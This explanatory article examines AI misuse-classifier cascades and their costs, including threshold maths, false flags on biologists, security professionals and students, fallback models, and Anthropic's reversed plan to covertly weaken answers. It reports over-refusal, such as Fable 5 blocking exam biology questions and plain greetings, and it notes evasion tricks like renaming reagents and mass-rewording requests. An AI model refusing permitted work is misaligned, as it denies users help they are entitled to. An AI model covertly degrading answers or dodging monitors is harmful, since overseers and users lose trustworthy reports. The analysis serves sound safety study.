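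In the month-long trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about one in every 110 escalated.

Escalation by itself is weak evidence of misuse. If ten requests in a million are harmful and a probe escalates about 55,000 of the million, at most about one in 5,500 escalated requests is harmful.

The researchers report that the system needs about a fortieth of the computing of an earlier one, in which a single external classifier read every exchange. That earlier system used 50% more computing than Anthropic's older design, which checked requests and answers separately, and the saving measured against the older design is about 29-fold. Some of the saving comes from a newer classifier model and more efficient software, which cut computing to a third even without the cascade.

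The probe's own contribution is easiest to see by comparison with Anthropic's first cascade, which used a small external classifier as its first stage. This classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second one and escalated about 10% of traffic. Taking the cost of the second classifier as 1, the average cost per exchange was

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \approx 0.43$$

More than three quarters of the compute went to the first stage, which had to process every request. A probe in its place uses almost none, so with 5.5% of traffic escalated, the average per request falls to about 0.055 times the compute of the stronger classifier. This eightfold reduction matches the paper's figure.

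### How to choose the two thresholds

The expected-cost rule for a single threshold extends to two. Let $c$ be the cost of the second check, and let $r_2$ and $f_2$ be its recall and false-positive rate on the requests it receives. For a request with probability $p$ of being harmful, the expected costs are:

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Let it through | $p\,C_{FN}$ |
| Flag it outright | $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ |
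| Escalate it | $c + p(1-r_2)\,C_{FN} + (1-p)f_2\,C_{FP}$ |

Escalating is the cheapest of the three when $p$ lies between

$$p_{\text{low}} = \frac{c + f_2 C_{FP}}{r_2 C_{FN} + f_2 C_{FP}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{high}} = \frac{(1-f_2)C_{FP} - c}{(1-r_2)C_{FN} + (1-f_2)C_{FP}}$$

Suppose that a false flag costs $1, a missed attack $10,000 and a second check one cent, and that the second check catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests. Without a second check, the system should flag a request when the chance of an attack is above 0.01%. With one, it should send requests to the second check when the chance is between about 0.0002% and 0.1%, and flag them outright only above that, so a legitimate request has to look ten times as suspicious before it is flagged without a second check.

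The lower limit is 1/45 of the old threshold, and the upper limit is about ten times the old threshold. The distances differ because a cheaper second check moves the lower limit down, while one that misses fewer attacks moves the upper limit up. A band extending equally far on both sides of the old threshold would therefore put at least one limit in the wrong place. Kramár and colleagues first tried such a symmetric band, which they describe as simple but suboptimal.

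Their better method works directly on labelled validation prompts and doesn't need calibrated probabilities. For each prompt, they calculate the error that would result from letting it through, flagging it, or sending it to the language model. They start with a policy that sends every prompt to the language model, then return prompts to the probe one end of the score range at a time, letting through the lowest-scoring prompts and flagging the highest-scoring ones. At each step, they choose the end that adds less error per call saved. The error sometimes falls, because the probe is right about some prompts that the language model gets wrong. The procedure is fast because what happens at one end doesn't affect the other. It produces a curve showing the lowest error available for each number of language model calls.

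To hit a spending target exactly, a developer may have to switch randomly between two pairs of thresholds. The Google team warns against doing this when detecting misuse, because an attacker could resend the same request until the more lenient pair applied. A single fixed pair is enough to reach the lowest error.

McKenzie and colleagues used a different rule, which would fail badly on live traffic. They escalated the cases whose scores were closest to the median, then averaged the probe's score with the second model's. They chose the median because their probes weren't well calibrated, so a score of 0.5 didn't reliably mark the doubtful cases. Half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell roughly at the boundary between high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. But if one request in 100,000 is harmful, the request with the median score is an ordinary one, so the rule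 would send ordinary requests to the second model and leave the suspicious ones to the probe.

On the balanced data, the cascade saved money. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters performed about as well when it read only the 40% of cases nearest the median as when it read all of them. A prompted model with 70 billion parameters, used on its own, performed best of the monitors tested, but a cascade came close at a fraction of the cost.

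### What the second check did for Google

Google's cascade had its lowest error when it sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It did better than either the selected probe or Flash alone, which had weighted errors of 2.64% and 2.04%. However, the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the settings the team compared, so the ranking could easily be different on new data.

The team also reports that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. This is hard to reconcile with the 8% figure, because consulting Flash on 8% of prompts should cost about a twelfth as much as consulting it on all of them, unless the escalated prompts are unusually short. An appendix puts the share at about 3% for the same setting, which would mean about a thirty-third of the cost. The two headline figures may describe different points on the curve, but the saving is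 large either way.

It is less clear whether the cascade helps security professionals. Flash wrongly flagged about twice as many short benign security prompts as the probe did, and it also did worse on benign security conversations with several turns, flagging 19.7% of them. The cascade allows some security requests that the probe alone would have flagged, but it also sends Flash some that the probe alone would have allowed, and Flash may flag them. The paper reports the cascade's performance as one weighted error, in which benign security prompts count for little, so the net effect could help or hurt these users.

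A developer could use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second model instead of Flash. Pro flagged no more of the short benign security prompts than the probe did, but it missed 16.0% of short attacks, compared with 8.6% for Flash. Kramár and colleagues recommend Flash, which had a lower weighted error at every level of spending, but a developer who gave more weight to wrongly flagging security users might choose Pro.

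Rewording the detection prompt has a similar effect. The researchers tried nine versions, and no alternative beat the original on both kinds of error. Switching between versions mostly traded false positives for missed attacks. So the second stage also has a kind of threshold, even though the language model only answers yes or no.

### When both stages make the same mistake

If the two stages make errors independently, the arithmetic is simple. A request is flagged only if both stages flag it, so the rates multiply:

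$$f = f_1 f_2, \qquad r = r_1 r_2$$

If the first stage escalates 5.5% of legitimate requests and the second flags 1% of those, the combined false-positive rate is 0.055%. If the first stage catches 95% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those, combined recall is 85.5%. The second stage therefore removes 99% of the first stage's false positives but misses a tenth of the attacks the first stage caught. This is usually a very good tradeoff, and the developer can recover some recall by lowering both thresholds.

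Hard negatives break the assumption that the probe and the second classifier make errors independently. Whatever raises a legitimate request's score on the probe, such as the name of a pathogen or a piece of exploit code, probably raises its score on the second classifier too. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of a million legitimate requests are specialist work in biology or security. The probe escalates 40% of the specialist requests and 4.8% of the rest. The second classifier then flags 5% of the escalated specialist requests and 0.1% of the other escalated requests.

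| | Requests | Escalated | Flagged in the end | Final false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist work | 20,000 | 8,000 | 400 | 2% |
| Everything else | 980,000 | 47,040 | 47 | 0.005% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 55,040 | 447 | 0.045% |

If the second classifier read all traffic and had the same error rates, it would flag about 0.2% of it. Multiplying this by the 5.5% that the probe escalates gives a combined rate of 0.011%. The actual rate in the example is four times as high, even though the example assumes that the two stages err independently within each group. Almost 90% of the false flags fall on specialists. The overall rates are close to those of Anthropic's production system, so figures like 5.5% and 0.05% are compatible with one false flag for every 50 requests from a specialist, but also with much lower rates.

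The second stage helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and an external classifier ranked the same exchanges less similarly than two external classifiers did. Averaging the scores of the probe and the external classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging those of two external classifiers, and used less compute.

This is encouraging, but the researchers measured the agreement on attempted attacks. The two classifiers tend to miss different attacks, but we don't know whether they also wrongly flag different scientists. There is some reason to expect them to flag the same ones, because the probe learned from labels produced by another external classifier, and all of these classifiers follow Anthropic's written rules on weapons. If those rules cover ordinary vaccine research, both stages will learn to flag it. A developer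 could check by running both stages on a few thousand requests from working scientists and counting how often both wrongly flag the same request.

Averaging the two stages' scores can also catch attacks that would get through if both stages had to flag a request. For example, if the probe gives an attack a high score and the classifier gives it a slightly negative one, the average may still be high enough to flag it. Averaging doesn't help when an attack gets a low probe score, because the attack never reaches the classifier.

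OpenAI has used a two-tier biology monitor whose first stage sorts content by topic and does not judge harm. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on OpenAI's 2025 documents, describe this stage as a fast classifier that "determines whether or not the content is related to biology". Only biology content goes on to a second check, which uses more compute. This works well for most users, since a question about tax law will almost never reach the second tier. But the first tier flags nearly every request from a biologist, so the biologist's false positive rate depends entirely on the second tier. Anthropic's first stage screens for harmful exchanges, so it can clear at least some of a biologist's work.

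A topic filter is simple to train and should have high recall on plainly worded questions, but it is weaker on disguised ones. Anthropic's testers got models to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", and a similar trick might hide a biology conversation from the filter.

OpenAI has continued to give biology its own safeguards. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three sizes of that model as highly capable in biology and chemistry, including the cheapest. A cheap first tier matters most for the cheapest model, because a monitor that reads everything could cost more than the answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested versions of a later model with and without the biology classifiers for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Without the classifiers, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, while every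 version with the full production safeguards refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of these requests even without the classifiers.

### What human reviewers can add

A person can be the last stage of a cascade, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest this as one use for the money that probes save. However, staffing severely limits how many exchanges people can review. Suppose a service handles ten million exchanges a day and flags 0.05% of them, or 5,000, for human review. At five minutes each, these take 417 hours, or 52 people working eight hours without a break. Covering all seven days takes 73 people if each works five days a week. If people had to read everything the probe escalated, at 5.5% of traffic, the company would need about 5,700 reviewers on duty every day.

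If ten exchanges in a million are harmful and the system catches 90% of them, each of the 52 reviewers reads 96 cases a day, and on average fewer than two of them are harmful. Axelsson worried that security officers would learn to ignore their alarms, and these reviewers could learn to ignore flagged cases in the same way.

Human review is also expensive compared with the error it prevents. At $60 an hour, a five-minute review costs $5, while a false flag costs $1 in the earlier example. On these figures, $p_{\text{high}}$ is negative, so the company should never send an individual request to a person. Human review makes more sense where a mistake costs the user far more than a dollar, as when someone loses an account they need for work.

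Human reviewers make some judgments better than a classifier does. A virologist may notice that a question makes sense only as part of a vaccine project, or that a supposed student is asking for details no course would cover. But a reviewer who has only the conversation, like the classifier, can't see the penetration tester's contract. To settle such a case, the reviewer needs more information, such as evidence from the user or a record of the account's other activity.

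Human review exposes users' private conversations to strangers, which automated escalation mostly avoids. If 2% of flags are correct, 98 of every 100 conversations that reviewers open belong to people who did nothing wrong. These conversations are likely to be sensitive, because a security professional may have pasted in a client's unpatched flaws or a scientist may have described unpublished results. Having a reviewer read them does the user some harm, even if the reviewer clears the request at once. To protect privacy, a company can hide names and show only the passage that raised the score. Google removed personal information from customer traffic before using it to train and test its probes. But a reviewer may need a name, an employer or an earlier message to recognise honest work, so hiding these details can lead to more false positives.

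Human review also delays the answer. Chatbot users expect a reply in seconds, and a reviewer needs minutes even without a queue. A team of exactly 52 would always have a queue, because it would have no spare time to clear the backlog from a busy day. The system therefore has to decide automatically whether to answer, and the reviewer can only correct the decision afterwards.

Waiting for human review is easier when a company is monitoring its own work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor on the company's internal use of the model that alerts staff, who can stop a task. Unlike a misuse probe, which looks for harmful intent in users, this monitor looks for misbehaviour by the model, and it doesn't expose customers' private conversations to staff.

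### Reviewing accounts instead of requests

Much of the cost of human review comes from checking the same people repeatedly. In the earlier example, 1% of users received all the false flags, around 50 each over four weeks. If flags cluster like that, 5,000 flags a day come from only about 100 new accounts a day. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each account, six or seven reviewers could do the work of 52. Once a reviewer has recognised that a user is a virologist, the company can also stop sending that person's routine questions for review.

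A longer history also gives the reviewer better evidence, because an attacker may split a task into steps that look harmless one by one. OpenAI uses a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. The company tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence, in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. The same approach might help detect a cyberattack planned over a week, provided the attacker stays on one account.

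Reviewers need more than a count of flags to tell an attacker from a legitimate user. A virologist who sends 100 legitimate requests in a month, each with a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, can expect five flags. An attacker who hides five harmful requests among 95 ordinary ones can expect about 4.5 if the system catches 90% of the harmful ones. A rule that suspends accounts after four flags would often suspend both. The reviewer has to compare the virologist with other virologists, or check what the flagged requests were about.

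Wrongly flagging an account also has longer-lasting effects than wrongly flagging a request. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests, across a wider range of dual-use topics, from users flagged as potentially high risk. This lets the company be more lenient with everyone else. But a virologist wrongly flagged as high risk will get more refusals on later questions, including ones the model would have answered from another account.

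## What the system does with a flagged request

A company can respond to a flagged request in several ways, which differ in how much they burden a legitimate user and how much help they withhold from an attacker.

| Response | Legitimate user | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Gets no answer and has to reword the request or go elsewhere | Gets no answer, but learns that this wording failed |
| Stopping an answer midway | Loses an answer that had already begun | Keeps any text that appeared before the stop |
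| Fallback to a weaker model | Gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one | Gets only the help the weaker model would give anyway |
| Hidden limits on the answer | Gets a worse answer and may take it for the model's best | Gets a worse answer and can't easily tell whether the attack worked |
| Logging for later review | Gets the normal answer, but a stranger may read the conversation | Gets full help now and may lose the account later |
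| Account suspension | Loses the model for all work | Loses the model until they open another account |

Companies often combine these measures. With Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a fallback and began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and partly to identify false positives.

### Why a milder response leads to more flags

In the earlier example, a false flag cost $1 and a missed attack $10,000, so the system should act when the chance of an attack is above 0.01%. Suppose the $1 was the cost of a refusal, and that a fallback costs the user only 10 cents. The threshold then drops to 0.001%. If a wrongful suspension costs someone $2,000 of work, the same formula gives a threshold of about 17%. (The right figure is probably somewhat lower, because a suspension also stops an attacker's later requests.)

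An attacker can usually choose the weaker model directly, so falling back to it gives them little they didn't already have. If the fallback gave attackers much more help than a refusal does, it would justify a smaller reduction in the threshold. The best argument for the fallback is that it withholds the stronger model's extra ability and still gives legitimate users a usable answer.

Legitimate users as a group can still end up worse off. Suppose a system that refuses flagged requests flags 500 legitimate requests in a million, and switching to fallbacks with a lower threshold raises this to 10,000. If each refusal costs users $1 and each fallback costs them $0.10, their total cost rises from $500 to $1,000. If the cost estimates are right, stopping the extra attacks is worth more than this increase, but the biologists and security professionals who receive most of the extra flags don't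 get most of the benefit.

### Fable 5's fallback

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that Opus 5 now answers blocked requests in biology, chemistry and life sciences, while Opus 4.8 still handles those in offensive cybersecurity. A virologist whose request is flagged therefore gets a better substitute than in June, so the flag does less harm even if the threshold stays the same. Security users haven't had this improvement, probably because Opus 5 has its own cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Opus 5 may itself fall back to Opus 4.8 on penetration testing and exploit generation.

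In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. Opus stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back to Fable. Fable may then fall back again, because the original request is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flag pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model.

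The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A programmer can therefore trigger a fallback by opening a project that contains someone else's exploit code.

Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% of sessions with a fallback doesn't measure how many answers came from the weaker model. If the tenth of fifty messages is flagged and the user never switches back, Opus answers 41 of them. Biologists would also have encountered the fallback far more often than this average, because the launch safeguards covered almost all of biology.

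### Why a fallback can halt an automated session

Someone chatting with Fable 5 can read the notice and carry on. A program that uses the model through Anthropic's API, the interface for software developers, gets no substitute answer by default. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, it gets a response with status code 200, which normally means success, a stop reason of "refusal", and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". If the classifier fires before the model has written anything, the response contains no text.

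A coding agent, which calls the model repeatedly to read files, edit them and run tests, may have no instructions for handling a refusal. If it sends the same request again, it will usually get another refusal. Software that watches for error codes won't detect the refusal, because a refusal isn't an error. If the classifier fires when the model has written only part of an edit, the developer should discard that part.

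Long tasks also give the classifier many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of calls, and the errors are independent, an agent that makes 300 calls overnight has a 26% chance of at least one false flag. The developer may find in the morning that the agent stopped after an hour.

Developers can prevent most of this by setting up a fallback themselves, and Anthropic offers an option that retries the request on a suitable model within the same call. But they have to set up the fallback everywhere their software calls the model. An agent may start other agents to do part of the work, and the main agent's fallback setting doesn't apply to calls inside its tools. The fallback also fails if the weaker model is overloaded or the developer has reached its usage limit, and it isn't available for requests submitted in bulk.

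After a successful fallback, Anthropic may send further requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour, to avoid attempts that Fable would probably decline again. The agent keeps working, but the weaker model may write the rest of the code because of one false flag.

This variation makes it hard to assign a single cost to a fallback. If halting an overnight job costs $50, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.5%, roughly 500 times the threshold for a chat user who loses 10 cents. A company that set one threshold based on chat users would flag far too many requests from automated jobs that have no fallback.

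*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded a switch to Opus in a separate log event rather than in the answer. Researchers testing the models could therefore credit Fable with work that Opus had done if they didn't search the logs.

### The dispute over hidden limits

Anthropic at first planned not to notify users or switch models when it flagged requests for help with frontier language model development, such as building the infrastructure to train very large models. It described these safeguards in the system card it published with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic worried that it would speed up other AI developers who might not have comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it expected some developers to ignore the ban.

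Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. The passage listed three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's activations to change its behaviour. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small set of weights, here to make the model less useful for the task.

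Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to text reproduced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The effect on those organisations could still be large. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic between them, Anthropic would have weakened its responses to as many as 30% of their requests. The estimate also doesn't separate correct flags from mistakes.

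Objections began within hours. They came from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". The policy analyst Dean Ball thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power.

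Some of these objections concern the restriction itself, and a visible notice wouldn't resolve them. But most of the anger was about the secrecy, and Anthropic agreed to end it within two days. It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in biology and cybersecurity, and that API users would receive a reason for the refusal. It apologised for making the wrong trade-off. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

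Anthropic originally argued that hidden safeguards are harder to probe for weaknesses, so they can be narrower and cause very few false positives. In the statement Willison reproduces, the company adds that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust, so hiding this one let it release the model sooner.

Silently weakening an answer may make a classifier harder to evade than announcing a block. Suppose an attacker has a program that writes 1,000 versions of a forbidden request. If the system announces each block, the program can sort the versions in minutes and build on those that got through. The developer then needs a wide margin, so that small changes of wording don't get a request past the classifier. If the system silently weakens answers instead, the attacker has to judge whether each one has been weakened, which may require running any code it contains. A narrow classifier could therefore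 remain effective for longer. The advantage is probably smallest against a rival AI company, which has the expertise to test the model on problems the company has already solved.

Critics answer that users can't correct an error they can't see. A researcher who sees a fallback notice can reword the request, switch to another company's model or report the mistake, but one who receives code that was weakened without notice may spend days looking for a fault in their own work. Because users wouldn't have known about false positives, Anthropic would also have received few reports of them, and so would have had less evidence for its claim that they were rare.

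Hidden limits also harm people whom the classifier never flags. Lambert wrote that he couldn't trust the model for his work on building other models. Any researcher near the boundary has the same problem, because they can't tell whether a disappointing answer is the model's best or the result of the safeguard. The cost formula omits this harm because it counts only a false positive's effect on the person flagged. If the formula included it, a hidden limit with very few false positives could easily do more harm to legitimate researchers than a visible one with many.

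*Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, also objects that hidden limits plausibly broke a commitment in Anthropic's constitution, which tells Claude to help as well as it can or make clear that it isn't doing so. The limits were imposed from outside, without changing what the model had learned. Forethought worries that a company could use similar methods against a political group or a single person, and that outsiders would struggle to find out. It proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind, and that they prominently disclose other interventions.

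Later evidence suggests that the safeguard could be visible without producing many false positives for long, since it seems to have become fairly precise within about three months. As of September 2026, Anthropic lists frontier model development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, though it doesn't publish the rates and uses its own definition of a false positive.

Anthropic also discourages probing by billing users for some refused requests, even when the model has written nothing. The charge applies to biology, frontier model development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused request of 2,000 tokens costs 2 cents. An attacker who tries 100,000 versions would pay $2,000, while a virologist with 100 refusals would pay $2. Anthropic exempts cybersecurity, so penetration testers don't pay for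 refusals. It says it chose the other categories for their low false-positive rates, but it doesn't count a flag on a virologist's dual-use question as a false positive, so virologists still pay for those refusals.

### How OpenAI and Google respond

OpenAI has also sent flagged requests to a weaker model. When it introduced GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex, OpenAI warned that its cybersecurity monitors might affect developers and security professionals while it calibrated them. In *Ask HN*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one user posted a log from February 2026 that listed the older GPT-5.2 as the responding model. Another reported that the switching had returned even though OpenAI had verified their account. Both reports are anecdotes, and the log doesn't show why the switch happened.

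*Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, by the developer Vaughan (2026), described the system in April. Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request, and the API's logs showed which model answered. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute everything a user sent until the restriction expired or the user resolved the flags through OpenAI's verified-access programme.

OpenAI describes a different approach for GPT-5.6, released later in 2026. For some cybersecurity and biology requests, the system pauses the answer and runs an additional automated check. The answer continues if it passes. Otherwise, the user sees the message "This content can't be shown". A user who doesn't want to wait may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, but OpenAI states that this control won't switch models silently. As in a cascade, a legitimate user loses only some time if the second check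 clears the answer.

Rerouting still seems to be in use. In July, Vaughan (2026) described Codex sending risky GPT-5.6 requests to GPT-5.2, and a November OpenAI help page lists a message about a fallback model among those that even approved security users may see.

OpenAI's response also depends on the account's recent history. After many potentially risky requests, OpenAI may run the additional checks on everything the user sends to the two larger GPT-5.6 models, including requests unrelated to security or biology. New flags can extend the period of additional checks, so someone who does penetration testing every day might rarely be free of them.

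Businesses that build on OpenAI's API can lose more. Under its *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily suspend access to the model when suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds. If the business gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may cut off the whole organisation, so a false positive on one customer could stop the service for thousands of others.

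Much less is public about what Google does. Its published research on probes is about detecting attacks, and users can learn little from it about whether a flag will lead to a refusal, a weaker answer or a log entry.

### What a wrongly flagged user can do

Users who think a single request was wrongly blocked can mostly just send feedback and try again. Anthropic asks them to report mistakes through a feedback button and suggests editing the message. OpenAI has a thumbs-down button, but using it doesn't immediately lift the extra checks on an account. For repeated blocks, OpenAI asks users to contact support with the exact message, the time, the request ID and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed. These options are unlikely to help users whose work is due the same afternoon.

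Users whose accounts are suspended can formally appeal. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users to log in and fill out a form so that staff can investigate. Anthropic promises to reply as soon as possible but sets no deadline. OpenAI also accepts appeals through a form. API users who lose access for cybersecurity reasons can ask support to restore it before a seven-day period ends, but a correct decision after that would not help them.

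Users have difficulty appealing a warning when they don't know what triggered it. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user claims to have done only ordinary web development and complains that the warning didn't identify the activity behind it. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the work was ordinary. But a user who gets such a warning can only describe all their recent work and hope that the explanation covers whatever was flagged.

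Probes make it harder to tell users why a request was flagged, because a probe produces only a score. A company could still show the user which passage scored highest, though that would also help an attacker learn what to change. Anthropic's API gives the category and a general explanation, which is enough for a virologist to guess why a question about growing a virus set off the biology classifier. This information is much less useful to a web developer whose work has nothing to do with the category named.

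## What over-flagging has cost researchers, students and security professionals

Most public evidence about how wrong flags affect legitimate users covers one model, Claude Fable 5, in the six months after its June 2026 launch. The evidence is strongest for students, because an outsider tested Fable 5 on exam questions and counted how many were blocked. Security professionals have mostly described their experiences without giving counts. For working biologists, the most useful source is Anthropic's account of what it blocks.

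### Students and exam questions

In June 2026, a little-known outside tester put 120 multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 and published the results as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The questions were the first 15 in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions that researchers use to test language models. The tester sent each question separately through Claude Code, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. As a control, Claude Opus 4.8 received the same questions in the same way and answered all 120.

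| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5 | True rates compatible with the result (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 78% to 100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45% to 92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32% to 84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27% to 79% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0% to 8% |
| Total | 43 of 120 | |

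The ranges in the last column are based only on the counts. The calculation assumes the questions are a random sample, but the first 15 questions in a file may not be.

The blocked questions included one on why natural selection favours tall giraffes and one on how long muscles take to rebuild their phosphocreatine after hard exercise. Neither answer would help an attacker. Anthropic has since said it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, and the test results support this. Some chemistry questions with no obvious biological content were also blocked, such as one on infrared spectroscopy and one on how many phases can coexist in a mixture.

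Fifteen questions per subject are too few to support the tester's conclusion that the classifier reacts more strongly to introductory teaching material than to virology. If the classifier treated both subjects alike, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The virology questions are also exam questions, so the test doesn't measure how Fable 5 treated real research. It does show that, at the time, the classifier did little to distinguish coursework from anything more dangerous.

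The overall rate of 36% means very little, because the tester picked five of the eight subjects for being close to what the classifiers guard against. An economics student would probably have seen no blocks, while a biology student would probably have had almost every question blocked. It is also easy to read too much into the zero for computer security, because those questions test knowledge of security, whereas most of the complaints from professionals concern requests to do security work. The test also covered only one tool at one point in time, and Anthropic has since changed the classifiers.

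How much a student lost depended on where they asked. In Anthropic's apps, blocked questions went to Opus 4.8, which is presumably good enough for high-school biology, though the test results don't include how many of its answers were right. In the tester's setup, Claude Code gave no substitute answer, only an error stating that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy", which could alarm a student who had asked about giraffes. A teacher who used a script to check a few hundred quiz questions would have received no answers to most of the biology ones.

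Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of benign requests on sensitive subjects through the API and 0.59% on Claude.ai. Anthropic ran those tests without its production classifiers, so the figures measure only how cautious the model itself is. Because almost all of the trouble came from the classifiers, nobody could have foreseen it from these figures.

### Working biologists

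Fable 5 also refused many graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions in biology, chemistry and physics, falls from about 93% to about 56% if refusals count as failures. Fewer than a tenth of the questions are in biology, so most of the refusals must have been in chemistry or physics, probably chemistry given what the outside test found. The article appeared while Fable 5 was suspended in June, so the score reflects the launch safeguards.

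These are still exam questions, but Anthropic itself has reported a problem for research. In its August post on its biology safeguards, the company wrote that even after it had loosened the classifier, Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

Anthropic illustrates the kind of work affected with captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A team looking for another such drug would have to ask how a toxin works and how to purify it, and a poisoner might ask the same questions. The team can use Opus 5, but nobody seems to have measured how much worse its research goes. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, leads on most of its life-science benchmarks, including protein design and organic chemistry. This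 suggests that the team does lose something, though a benchmark lead is a poor guide to how many weeks a laboratory would save.

### Security professionals

Security researchers complained loudly about Fable 5, though Anthropic had warned them in February to expect some friction. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, wrote that the model rejected anything even tangentially related to security, "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post." SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public* quotes her and reports that security veteran Matt Suiche told TechCrunch that a request to "write secure code" set off the safeguards.

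Others described the same problem in everyday defensive work. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* reports second-hand that a researcher at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found that Fable 5 sent requests for help with incident response, basic forensics and writing detection rules to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Varin Khera, co-founder of the security company SECStrike.ai, whose team found that prompts about impact analysis or CVEs (publicly catalogued software flaws) frequently triggered the fallback.

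If these accounts are accurate, most of the blocks they describe were mistakes even by Anthropic's narrow definition of a false positive. Anthropic lists secure coding, incident response, security news and questions about historical vulnerabilities as benign uses that its classifiers shouldn't catch. Penetration testers have a different complaint, because Anthropic intends to block much of what they do.

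None of these practitioners said how many requests they had tried, and people are more likely to post about a ridiculous refusal than about requests that worked. Khera said that the team saw far more blocks than Anthropic's "roughly 5% false-positive rate", but Anthropic's launch figure was an average for all users and included correct blocks. A firm that uses the model mostly for security would expect to exceed that average even if the classifiers worked as intended.

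By contrast, the one published count from security work found no safety refusals in 200 tasks. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, asked the model to repair real vulnerabilities in open-source software. Compagna works for Endor Labs, a software security company, and published the results the day after the model's launch. If the tasks were independent of one another, zero refusals in 200 suggests a true refusal rate below about 1.5% for work of this kind.

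This is hard to reconcile with Suiche's report that merely asking for secure code was enough. The wording of the requests may explain the difference. The description of at least one of Compagna's tasks didn't mention the flaw's CVE number, and Khera's team found that CVEs were among the troublesome terms. A classifier may well react less to a request to fix a function than to a request to fix a named vulnerability, even when both require the same work. Compagna may also have missed some switches, because he inspected the conversations for blocks and warnings, but Claude Code records a switch to Opus in a separate log event.

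The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a session that Fable 5 refused although the user had typed only "hello!" and had no files open. It also lists a bug report from someone who was blocked when asking for help with a résumé for a job as an application security architect. The outlet is not a strong source, and its headline misuses the 5% figure. The résumé block is easier to understand, because such a résumé consists largely of security vocabulary. The greeting might have been blocked because of a software bug or something in the text that Claude Code adds to every request.

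### How Anthropic narrowed the safeguards

Anthropic's first change after launch, a July classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' bypass, also flagged more routine coding than before. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

By contrast, the August rewrite of the biology rules cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Experts inside and outside Anthropic had commented on the new rules. The company expected patients asking about lab results and students learning biology to benefit most, and doctors to get more help with clinical tasks.

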